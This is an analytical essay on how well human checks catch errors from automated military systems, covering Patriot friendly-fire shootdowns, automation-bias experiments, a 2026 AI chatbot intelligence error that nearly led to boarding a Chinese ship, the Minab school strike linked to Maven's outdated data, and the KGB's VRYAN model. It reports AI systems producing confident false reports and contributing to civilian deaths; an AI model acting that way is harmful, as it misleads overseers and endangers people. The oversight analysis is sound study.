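In the early hours of 23 March, local time, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery received no reply to an electronic "friend or foe" query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide, and fired.

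*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, lists many contributory factors. The Patriot computer's classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than just those Iraq was known to have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could have queried a second, unencrypted identification mode, but nobody had loaded its codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about the airspace around them.

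The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but not how to recognise a false alarm. If the crew that shot down the Tornado had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The American investigation, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent.

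The missing reply seems to have been counted twice. The computer had already used it as one of the criteria for classifying the track as hostile, so it could not independently confirm that classification. A crew that treats it as confirmation makes the same mistake as the leader who counts a second alarm from a sensor that only repeats the first. Useful confirmation would have had to come from another source, such as another unit's radar or the published routes for returning aircraft.

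### The F/A-18

Commanders responded by having batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready", which was supposed to guarantee a second check. Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

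On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. There are two accounts of how it happened. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes US Central Command's findings that one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command center, which made the same mistake, as did a second battery after that. Each report made the others "increasingly confident", and the center ordered the launch of two missiles.

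In Hawley's account, the radar showed a ballistic missile track where there was no missile because of electromagnetic interference, not because it had misidentified the jet. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile near the predicted point and locked on to the F/A-18.

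In the first account, a misidentification spread through three posts. Their errors were correlated, so their agreement added little evidence that the identification was right. In the second, a false alarm was followed by an execution error, because the system fired when the officer had decided only to get ready. The standby rule worked only if the officer remembered, within seconds, which mode the batteries were in. The public evidence does not show which account is right, but human checking failed in both.

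The inquiries also differed on blame. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer for not stopping the engagement. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command announced no disciplinary action, although NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that the command's investigation had also found violations of standard launch procedures.

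### The Defense Science Board's review

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, eight of them successfully and the ninth probably so. The board also identified three failings behind the attacks on friendly forces. The encrypted friend-or-foe system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery isolated. Patriot also operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor fit for airspace full of friendly aircraft.

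Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the campaign, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. Even at that low rate, the two aircraft made up 18% of the 11 targets Patriot engaged, because there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. The same effect made most alarms false in the invented warning system, where real attacks were rare.

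The board proposed giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argued that the trouble began much earlier, in the way the Pentagon bought software. The contractor, Raytheon, largely left user feedback until development was almost complete, when it was too late to change the basic design, so operators had to deal with the problems the designers had not solved. If Ding is right, telling operators to be more careful is a weak remedy.

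The same problem appeared at sea in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an F/A-18 returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman for an incoming missile and shot it down (The Washington Times, 2025). The ship also narrowly missed a second jet. The Navy's investigation, described in Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), pointed to a series of missteps in the final minutes and a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

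### What a human check is worth

Suppose a machine misidentifies 1% of objects, and a person who checks each one independently catches 90% of its mistakes. (These numbers are invented, like the others in this calculation.) Then only 0.1% of objects end up with the wrong label. Now suppose the person simply defers to the machine in 70% of cases and checks properly in the other 30%. The share of mistakes that get through is

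0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 0.1% = 0.73%

The person is present in every case, but catches only 27% of the mistakes instead of 90%. In general, if the machine's error rate is e, the person defers in a share d of cases, and catches a share c of mistakes when checking, the rate that gets through is

e × [d + (1 − d) × (1 − c)]

A more accurate machine can make this worse. Suppose engineers halve the machine's error rate to 0.5%, and a crew that used to check everything now trusts it enough to defer 70% of the time. The rate of uncaught mistakes rises from 0.1% to 0.365%. Some evidence supports the behaviour this example assumes. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, a 2016 review of automation bias research found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

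Deference is only one way a human check can fail. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado might have thought as hard as anyone could in a minute and still fired, because nearly everything they knew came from the same equipment that had misidentified the aircraft. For such mistakes, c is close to zero however conscientious the person is.

### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured deference in an experiment run in 2022 and published in 2024. The participants were 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia, with only city-dwellers included in China and Russia. They had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds in which they first gave their own answer. In most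 of these rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from an algorithm or a human analyst, which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

Across the full sample, participants were more likely to change their answers when the adviser was an algorithm, especially a well-tested one. Horowitz adds that people with little knowledge and experience of AI were prone to overconfidence in it, and so to automation bias.

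In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covers the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the right answer.

| | General public | West Point cadets |
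|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice from the algorithm, share of all rounds analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow correct advice, share of all rounds analysed | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The adjusted figures account for differences in age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and accuracy in the practice rounds. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public sample was about equally likely to do so for either.

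This is encouraging, but it does not show that trained officers are safe from automation bias. The cadets were students doing a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, and training is only one possible reason for their lower rate. They were also much better at the task, with 77% accuracy in practice against 52% for the public. Members of the public were doing hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

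The experiment's design also made deferring to the machine harder than it is at a Patriot console. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the algorithm's, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw the missile symbol first. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine raises no alarm. An older experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, which Horowitz cites, did find such errors. People with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid, partly because they missed events that the aid had not flagged.

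### Rejecting a correct machine

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output even when it is right. The study's measure of aversion, the 44% to 45% in the table, probably overstates the problem by making it look much bigger than automation bias. According to the paper, the measure counts only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer, but the public sample's 1,592 rounds are close to the number expected if every easier round with algorithmic advice were included (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9 = 1,560). If so, the figure includes many people who were already right and had nothing to change. The paper also warns that its measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

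Even a slight aversion to a good machine's answers can cause many errors, because most of those answers are right. Suppose the hypothetical machine classifies 10,000 objects and gets 100 wrong, and a person checking its work wrongly overrules 2% of its correct answers. That person adds 198 errors, more than the 100 they could correct.

| | Machine's mistakes that get through | Correct answers wrongly overruled | Total mistakes |
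|---|---|---|---|
| No human check | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Human checks every case | 10 | 198 | 208 |
| Human defers in 70% of cases | 73 | 59 | 132 |

The diligent checker removes 90 mistakes and adds 198. To reduce the total, the checker would have to overrule fewer than about 0.9% of the correct answers. The check may still be worthwhile if the mistakes it removes do much more harm than those it adds, as when it prevents a nuclear launch but causes some unnecessary delays. It may not be worthwhile for a battery facing real missiles.

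The usual example of people rejecting a machine's output with fatal results is from 3 July 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the plane was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. *What is Human in Judgment?* presents this as a crew rejecting correct data from a machine.

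Ding's account makes that doubtful. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitudes at different times in their heads or on scratch pads during a fight. An engineer who had served in Vietnam had argued for an indicator for this in the 1970s and lost. Aegis may also have automatically reassigned the airliner's track number to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. If so, the crew did not reject the machine's answer, because when they asked about the airliner, it gave them the American plane's correct altitude.

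A better example of distrust comes from Iraq, where the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence, after the F/A-18's loss. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot out of the fight. By luck, there were no more missiles for it to stop. In 1991 a timing error in Patriot's software had let a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers. Distrust played no part in those deaths, but a crew that ignored a correct warning could lose as many people.

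### Trust over a technology's life

Horowitz argues that these two failures tend to occur at different times. At first, users expect more from a new technology than it can do and fail to look for its mistakes. Horowitz cites the Patriot shootdowns as an example. Accidents and disappointments then lower trust even as the technology improves, so people reject tools that would help them. Union generals in the American Civil War, for instance, kept muzzle-loading rifles when better breech-loading and repeating rifles were available. Trust comes to match performance once users have enough experience.

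Horowitz calls the model notional, and Patriot's history fits it only partly. The Army began cautiously in 1984, became overconfident after 1991, and lost its authority to fire in 2003. Trust did swing from too much to too little, but this happened two decades into the system's life, and the overconfidence came from success in war rather than the novelty of the technology.

A more serious difficulty is knowing which period one is in, because trust is too high or too low only relative to how reliable the system really is. Patriot crews got feedback, but only through shootdowns that killed friendly aircrew. Nuclear warning officers have no real attacks to learn from, so they could spend decades in the first period without finding out. Horowitz suggests that a little excess distrust might be useful in nuclear warning as a hedge against automation bias. That seems sensible for a decision to launch,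 at least in a state with a secure second strike.

### Overload and blind spots

Even well-placed trust may break down in a crisis. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) argued in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing AI systems could help cause a nuclear war by amplifying people's cognitive blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information.

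Information overload would weaken a human check because people with too much to read are likely to defer more often and to catch fewer mistakes when they do check. If the person who defers in 70% of cases caught only 50% of mistakes in the rest, instead of 90%, the rate of uncaught mistakes in the invented example would rise from 0.73% to 0.85%, close to the rate with no check. Overload can also occur without AI. Later studies of the Vincennes attributed the crew's errors to overload and unwieldy displays.

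Adding more checkers helps less when they share blind spots. If each checker catches 90% of mistakes and one alone would let through 0.1% of objects with the wrong label, a second, independent checker would cut that to 0.01%. If both miss the same mistakes, the figure stays at 0.1%. The command center and two batteries that, by Central Command's account, agreed about the F/A-18 were closer to the second case.

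Slovic and Lin warn about what could happen but do not estimate how likely it is. AI could also reduce overload by filtering information, but leaders would never see what was filtered out, and people cannot catch mistakes in material they are not shown.

### Is a human in the loop enough?

Governments often answer concerns about military AI by promising to keep a "human in the loop". The US promise in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review is fairly broad, covering all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. Lin (2025), in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, asked what such promises would mean if the president learned about the world only from screens driven by a GPT model. A human would still decide whether to launch, but every belief behind that decision would come from the machine. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*,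 argues similarly, citing an incident in the 2026 war with Iran in which AI misled the US military about a Chinese ship.

The Patriot cases support these doubts. Weapons like the Patriot have long operated under a requirement for "positive human control". Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined this requirement, and that it could mean little more than a "warm body" at the console. In Hawley's experience, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and then taking over within seconds when it is wrong.

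Human checks can still be useful. Petrov rejected a machine's warning for reasons its calculations did not include. The West Point results suggest that some people are much harder to mislead than others, perhaps partly because of training. But a check this good needs separate evidence and enough time to use it, and some attacks allow neither. Hawley accepts that against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, operators who insist on supervising every engagement could be overwhelmed.

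So a human in the loop is not a sufficient safeguard, and a promise to include one is little guide to how many mistakes that person will catch. Militaries could measure this by putting known errors into realistic exercises and counting how many get through. After 2003, the Army changed its Patriot training to include incidents like the shootdowns and to teach operators to question the system's classifications. Yet Hawley reported in 2017 that the same kinds of mistake still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script.

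## Two intelligence errors in the 2026 war with Iran

The Patriot crews had about a minute to question what their screens showed. Commanders usually have longer to question an intelligence report. Even so, during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, one error in American intelligence almost led US forces to board a Chinese ship, and another appears to have led them to bomb an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Both errors were misidentifications, because the ship's cargo and the school were real but the intelligence misclassified them.

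### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the first error on CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, the US military had circulated an intelligence report saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command. According to Schuler (2026), *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the analyst queried an AI chatbot using intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and got the cargo wrong. The analyst also had AI write up the result in the usual format for intelligence reports. Forces then began preparing to intercept the ship. Shortly before the planned boarding,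 officials examined the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

CNN's account came from four anonymous people, who did not all vouch for the same details. According to an extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of them described armed personnel preparing to board. One of those two and a third person said that military planes were in the air. Only one person said that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war", the most quoted words in the account.

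Many outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on CNN, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Some details also changed in the retelling. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) attributed the details of the boarding to all four people. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* said that an analyst at Special Operations Command discovered the error. This appears to be a misreading of CNN's sentence about the officials who discovered it.

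The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, which had supplied the information about the manifest, did not respond to CNN. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to AFP's story in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Within days, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked that inspectors general get unrestricted access to investigate this incident and the Minab strike. Their letter, described in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), cites public reports, so it doesn't independently confirm either incident.

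CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The type of chatbot may matter little, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones. It is also unclear why the chatbot went wrong. The senators wrote of a "potential AI-hallucination", an answer that a model makes up without support from its sources. But the chatbot could also have misread a genuine entry in the manifest or repeated a false claim from a public website. A better model might fix the first two problems but not the third.

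The most important unknown, which Keating points out, is how officials caught the error. If a mandatory review before every boarding caught it, the safeguard worked, though very late. If an official happened to get curious, the US military avoided a confrontation with China by luck, and the next false report might go unnoticed.

### What readers lose when AI writes the report

A good intelligence report shows where the information came from and how sure the analyst is. A chatbot can merge an intercepted message, a web page and its own guess into one fluent paragraph, and using AI again to tidy the format can remove any remaining hints of doubt. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming program at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to tell others how uncertain their data is. With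 AI, she said, "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment", and much harder to see where the data came from.

Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. The term fits the analyst better than the commanders, who seem to have believed they were reading an ordinary report from a human analyst. Officers trained to be suspicious of machines would have had no reason to apply that training.

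A report's familiar format used to be some evidence that it was right, because someone had to gather the sources, weigh them and write it, and that work weeded out some mistakes. AI can now produce the same format without the work. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose one suspect ship in 1,000 carries nuclear components, and analysts using traditional methods report them on 90% of the ships that have them and 0.1% of the ships that don't. The likelihood ratio is 900, so by Bayes' rule a report raises the probability that a ship carries components from 0.1% to 47%. Now suppose an analyst with a chatbot also reports components on 90% of the ships that have them, but wrongly reports them on 5% of the others. The likelihood ratio falls to 18, and the probability after a report is only 1.8%.

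A commander who cannot tell the two kinds of report apart has to treat them alike. If the chatbot method produces one assessment in ten, the overall rate of wrong reports among ships without components is 0.59%, and the probability that a reported ship carries components drops to 13%. A small share of unlabelled AI reports therefore removes most of the value of the careful ones. The senators similarly worried that errors of this kind would weaken confidence in US intelligence among the public and foreign partners.

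Labels would help, because a commander who knew how each report was produced could use the right figure for it. The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI already require its systems to be traceable. But CNN reported that different parts of the military and intelligence agencies use different tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy aims to give three million civilian and military staff access to leading models at every level of classification, so the share of AI-assisted reports is likely to grow.

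### When a check looks worth making

A report that overstates its certainty also does damage by discouraging people from checking it. Suppose a wrongful boarding causes a loss of 100 units, and a check causes a loss of 5, including the delay. The check catches 90% of errors and, for simplicity, never rejects a correct report. These numbers are also illustrative.

| | Stated confidence of 80% | Stated confidence of 99% |
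|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from boarding without a check | 20 | 1 |
| Loss that the check appears to prevent | 18 | 0.9 |
| Cost of the check | 5 | 5 |
| Sensible choice on these figures | Check | Skip the check |

In general, a check is worthwhile when

(1 − stated confidence) × share of errors caught × harm from a wrongful boarding > cost of the check

With these values, the commander checks a report only if its stated confidence is below 94.4%. If the stated confidence is 99% but reports like this one are right only 80% of the time, the commander skips the check and faces an expected loss of 20. Checking would have meant a loss of 5 for the check itself and an expected loss of 2 from the errors it missed, for a total of 7. The overconfident report therefore raises the expected loss by 13, even though the commander reasoned correctly from the stated confidence.

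Overconfidence does this much harm only when the inflated figure moves a report across the line. A report with a stated confidence of 90% and a true accuracy of 80% also overstates its accuracy, but it falls below the line, so it gets the same check as before.

Commanders will also have trouble discovering the overconfidence if they check only the doubtful reports. They will find many errors in those, but none in the confident reports until they act on a wrong one. They can avoid this problem by checking some confident reports at random. In the example, ten random checks would add a loss of 50, half the loss from one wrongful boarding. If 20% of the confident reports are wrong, the ten checks have an 86% chance of revealing at least one error. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is 9%. Finding an error would therefore strongly suggest that the stated confidence is too high.

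In the calculation so far, a wrongful boarding is a limited loss. Suppose that boarding a Chinese ship by mistake also carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a war with a harm of 1,000,000. That raises the expected harm of the mistake from 100 to 1,100. At a stated confidence of 99%, the check now appears to prevent a loss of 9.9, so it is worth making after all. A commander who accounts for the risk of war would skip it only above a confidence of about 99.5%. The confidence required to skip the check should therefore be much higher for a Chinese ship than for a local smuggler's boat.

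### The school in Minab

No check stopped the strike on the school in Minab on the first day of the war. Keating gives the death toll as more than 150 people, mostly children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that about 120 children died. Both figures can be right, since the first includes everyone who died and the second only the children.

Keating writes that the strike was "likely due to outdated data" in Palantir's Maven Smart System. Newsweek, summarizing press reports that cite US officials, also mentions ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outdated data is the leading explanation, but the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike. How much Maven contributed is even less certain.

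*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports Palantir's statement that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This is consistent with the explanation that the data were out of date, because software that passes on a wrong entry from someone else's database has, in a narrow sense, worked as designed. The design may still not have been good enough. A system that recommends targets could reasonably warn users when the underlying intelligence is old, and the public accounts don't make clear whether Maven did.

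Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model, Claude, at the time of the strike. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. If a supplier cannot find out how the military used its model in a disputed strike, it will struggle to correct any mistake the model made.

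According to Keating's summary of a September Bloomberg report, Palantir responded to the strike with upgrades meant to make Maven review the underlying intelligence again before it makes a recommendation. The upgrades suggest that the earlier version reviewed its intelligence less thoroughly, or not at all, though they are not an admission of fault.

Old data produce overconfidence that is easy to miss. Suppose analysts were 99% sure that a building was a military site when they entered it in a database, and that 1% of such buildings change use each year (an invented rate; the real one may be higher or lower). After ten years without an update, the probability that the entry is still right has fallen to about 90%. If the system still displays 99%, a planner using the 94.4% threshold from the boarding example would skip the check, but would make it if the system displayed 90%. Reviewing the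 intelligence again, as the upgraded Maven is supposed to do, would correct this as long as the review uses information newer than the database.

### A thousand targets in a day

The school was one of 1,000 targets that US forces struck on the first day, or one every 86 seconds on average, in a barrage that Maven made possible. At a hypothetical error rate of 1%, planners should expect ten wrong targets. If the errors were independent, the chance of a day without any would be about 1 in 23,000.

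The 1% error rate may be an underestimate for some systems. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that Lavender, an AI system the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify Hamas targets, made errors as much as 10% of the time, and that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its choices. At that rate, a list of 1,000 targets would contain 100 errors. Lavender and Maven are different systems, so Lavender's error rate is not a reliable guide to Maven's accuracy.

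More accurate software can still cause more mistakes if it also allows more strikes. Suppose a staff without AI can prepare 100 targets a day and gets 2% of them wrong, while a staff with AI prepares 1,000 and gets 1% wrong. The error rate halves, but errors per day rise from two to ten. The extra 900 strikes could justify the additional errors if they were valuable enough. But planners who can strike only 100 targets will presumably choose the ones they are surest of and value most. Targets further down the list are less likely to be right, and hitting them does less good even if they are, so they are the most likely to fall below the threshold of the strike-or-wait rule, even when average accuracy is high.

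A large number of targets can also exceed what analysts have time to check. If a proper check takes one hour, twenty analysts working eight-hour days can check only 160 of 1,000 targets in a day. With the same 1% error rate and checks that catch 90% of errors, about 8.6 of the ten expected errors would get through. A military can avoid some of this shortage by preparing its first-day targets months in advance. But early checks go out of date, so analysts need to review the list again shortly before the attack, when they have the least time.

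Planners can do better by first checking the targets where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 targets are near places full of civilians, where a mistaken strike would do 100 times as much harm as elsewhere. Checking only those 50 would remove about three-quarters of the expected harm from errors, with a twentieth of the work. But planners have to know which 50 to check, and if the database that wrongly lists a school as a military site is also their source of information about nearby civilians, the school will not be among them. They need a separate source, such as recent imagery or someone who knows the area.

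### Who pays for the mistake

The error in Minab harmed children and their families, who had no part in the American decision. Their deaths belong in C, the term in the strike-or-wait formula for the harm from acting on a false belief. But each government sets its own value for C, and an attacker can set it without fully counting foreign civilians. The attacker itself may suffer only indirect harm, such as damage to its reputation and its relations with allies.

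Giving too little weight to other people's losses can lead a commander to skip a check, just as overconfidence can. In the boarding example, suppose a commander has an honest 80% confidence but counts the harm from a wrongful action as 5 instead of 100. The check then appears to prevent a loss of only 0.9, the same as with a stated confidence of 99%, so the commander skips it.

China could have done more harm to the United States in return than Iran could. A wrongful boarding would have endangered the ship's crew and the American boarding party first, but China could then have retaliated, and it has nuclear weapons while Iran has none. Even a purely self-interested American commander therefore had a reason to check the report about the ship, and that reason was missing in Minab. The senators drew a similar distinction when they called for especially strong standards where intelligence might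 prompt action "against a nuclear-armed adversary". Deterrence would lead us to expect that Iranian schoolchildren get less protection than Chinese sailors, though this is hard to defend morally.

The ship was a single target, and officials had time to take a second look at it, whereas the school was one of a thousand targets. That difference may explain why they caught the first error and missed the second. Two cases are too few to tell whether it also mattered that China was more dangerous than Iran.

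If the boarding had gone ahead, it could have led to inadvertent escalation. The Americans would have believed they were stopping nuclear proliferation. The Chinese government could have found out what the ship was carrying and learned that the accusation was false. It might well have seen the American explanation as a pretext, and the Americans might have thought its denials were lies.

It is much less clear how likely war would have been. The single source who said the report "almost started a war" may have exaggerated, judging by an earlier American mistake. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. China rejected the explanation that it was an accident, and crowds attacked the US embassy in Beijing, but President Clinton apologised and the crisis passed. That mistake did more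 immediate harm than a boarding probably would have. However, China's military is far stronger now, and a boarding during another war could have been harder to contain.

### Analysts made such errors before AI

The Belgrade bombing also supports the most natural objection to blaming AI for the errors of 2026. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that officers had used a flawed method to locate their intended target, a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. No chatbot was involved, but out-of-date data still got through several layers of review, much as seems to have happened in Minab.

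The incident with the Chinese ship also has a precedent. In 1993, the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a standoff at sea, inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. The two governments had arranged the inspection, which gave the United States a check that did not depend on its own intelligence. After the 2026 incident, Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University, called for China and the United States to set up mechanisms to keep technological failures from turning into security crises. Feng (2026) reported the proposal in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. An agreed way to ask about a suspicious cargo would be useful whether a person or a machine had flagged it.

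The objection is right that AI did not invent either kind of error, but that doesn't mean the risk is unchanged. An analyst with a chatbot can produce more reports in a day, and a military with Maven can strike more targets, so the same error rate leads to more errors. Mistakes may also become more correlated, because two careless analysts who ask the same model the same question may well get the same wrong answer.

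It is unclear whether AI has raised or lowered the error rate. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive, but a count of errors means little without the total number of reports and the error rate for analysts working without AI. The military could test AI's effect by giving analysts with and without it the same old cases, with known answers, and comparing their mistakes and stated confidence. The senators asked investigators to find out whether there had been other significant failures in AI-assisted targeting that the public had not heard about, and an answer would supply some of the missing information.

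## The KGB's computer model of the balance of power

The American errors of 2026 concerned one ship and one school, but a government can also misjudge how its strength compares with an enemy's and how a war between them would go. In the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet Union's security and intelligence service, began using a computer to make this comparison.

Most public knowledge of the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), which advises the White House. The US government declassified the review in 2015 with many passages blacked out. The Board never saw the model's data, and the review qualifies many of the details with "reportedly".

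### Forty thousand inputs and one score

The KGB developed the program in the mid-1970s and put it into service in 1979, according to PFIAB. It was called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". It held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, reportedly received the results once a month.

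The program expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power, which the KGB fixed at 100.

| Soviet score (United States = 100) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The score the model calculated by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

KGB analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it gained decisive superiority. If the model's score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could not guarantee Soviet security.

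It is unclear what the Soviet Union would have done if its score had fallen below 40. One sentence in the report describes it launching a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks, but censors blacked out the start of the sentence, so readers can't tell whether this was Soviet policy or one informant's opinion. The Board also wrote that the model apparently had no link to military plans, and it found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the score. The report's summary is less careful, describing the model as a way to warn when a pre-emptive Soviet attack "might be justified".

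### What the score left out

Labour and raw materials mattered greatly in the Second World War because it lasted for years. They matter much less in a surprise nuclear attack, where the most important factor is how many of the victim's weapons survive. A rational attacker weighs its gain against the probability and harm of retaliation, and a weaker Soviet economy would affect these only if it weakened the Soviet second-strike capability. The score could therefore have fallen from 60 to 45 without making an American attack any more attractive.

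The Board thought that Soviet forces really were vulnerable, because the bombers were not on alert and most of the missile submarines were in port. Using American simulations, it estimated that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed to achieve its wartime objectives. But that is still about 1,500 warheads, more than enough to destroy every large American city, so Soviet forces could still have deterred an attack even if they were much too weak to win a nuclear war.

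The premise about American intentions was also doubtful. The United States had a far greater nuclear advantage in the 1950s and did not attack.

A single score also doesn't show how uncertain it is. Suppose the true score was 45 and each monthly calculation had a random error with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 5 points. The 5-point figure is invented, because the Board's report gives no margin of error. About one calculation in six would then fall below 40 by chance, and if the errors were independent, the chance of this happening at least once in a year would be 87%. In practice, many of the errors would have come from badly chosen weights, which stay the same from month to month. The scores would then have been steady, and the Politburo might have mistaken steady scores for accurate ones.

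The Board suspected that a numerical model especially appealed to Soviet leaders because nearly all of them had trained as engineers. It could not establish how much the score influenced them.

### Operation RYAN

In May 1981 the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, told a KGB conference that the new US administration was actively preparing for war. The KGB then began a worldwide search for signs of an attack, called Operation RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". It told officers abroad to look for NATO's war plans and to watch blood drives, slaughterhouses, banks, and the movement of jewellery and rare paintings. From February 1983, officers in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new.

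PFIAB describes a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which anxious leaders demanded more reports, which made them more anxious. Moscow praised the London office for a report on a local campaign for blood donors. In March 1984 the office sent a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance", about a cruise missile exercise its officers had read about in a British newspaper. Most of those officers doubted an attack was coming, but they sent what Moscow had asked for.

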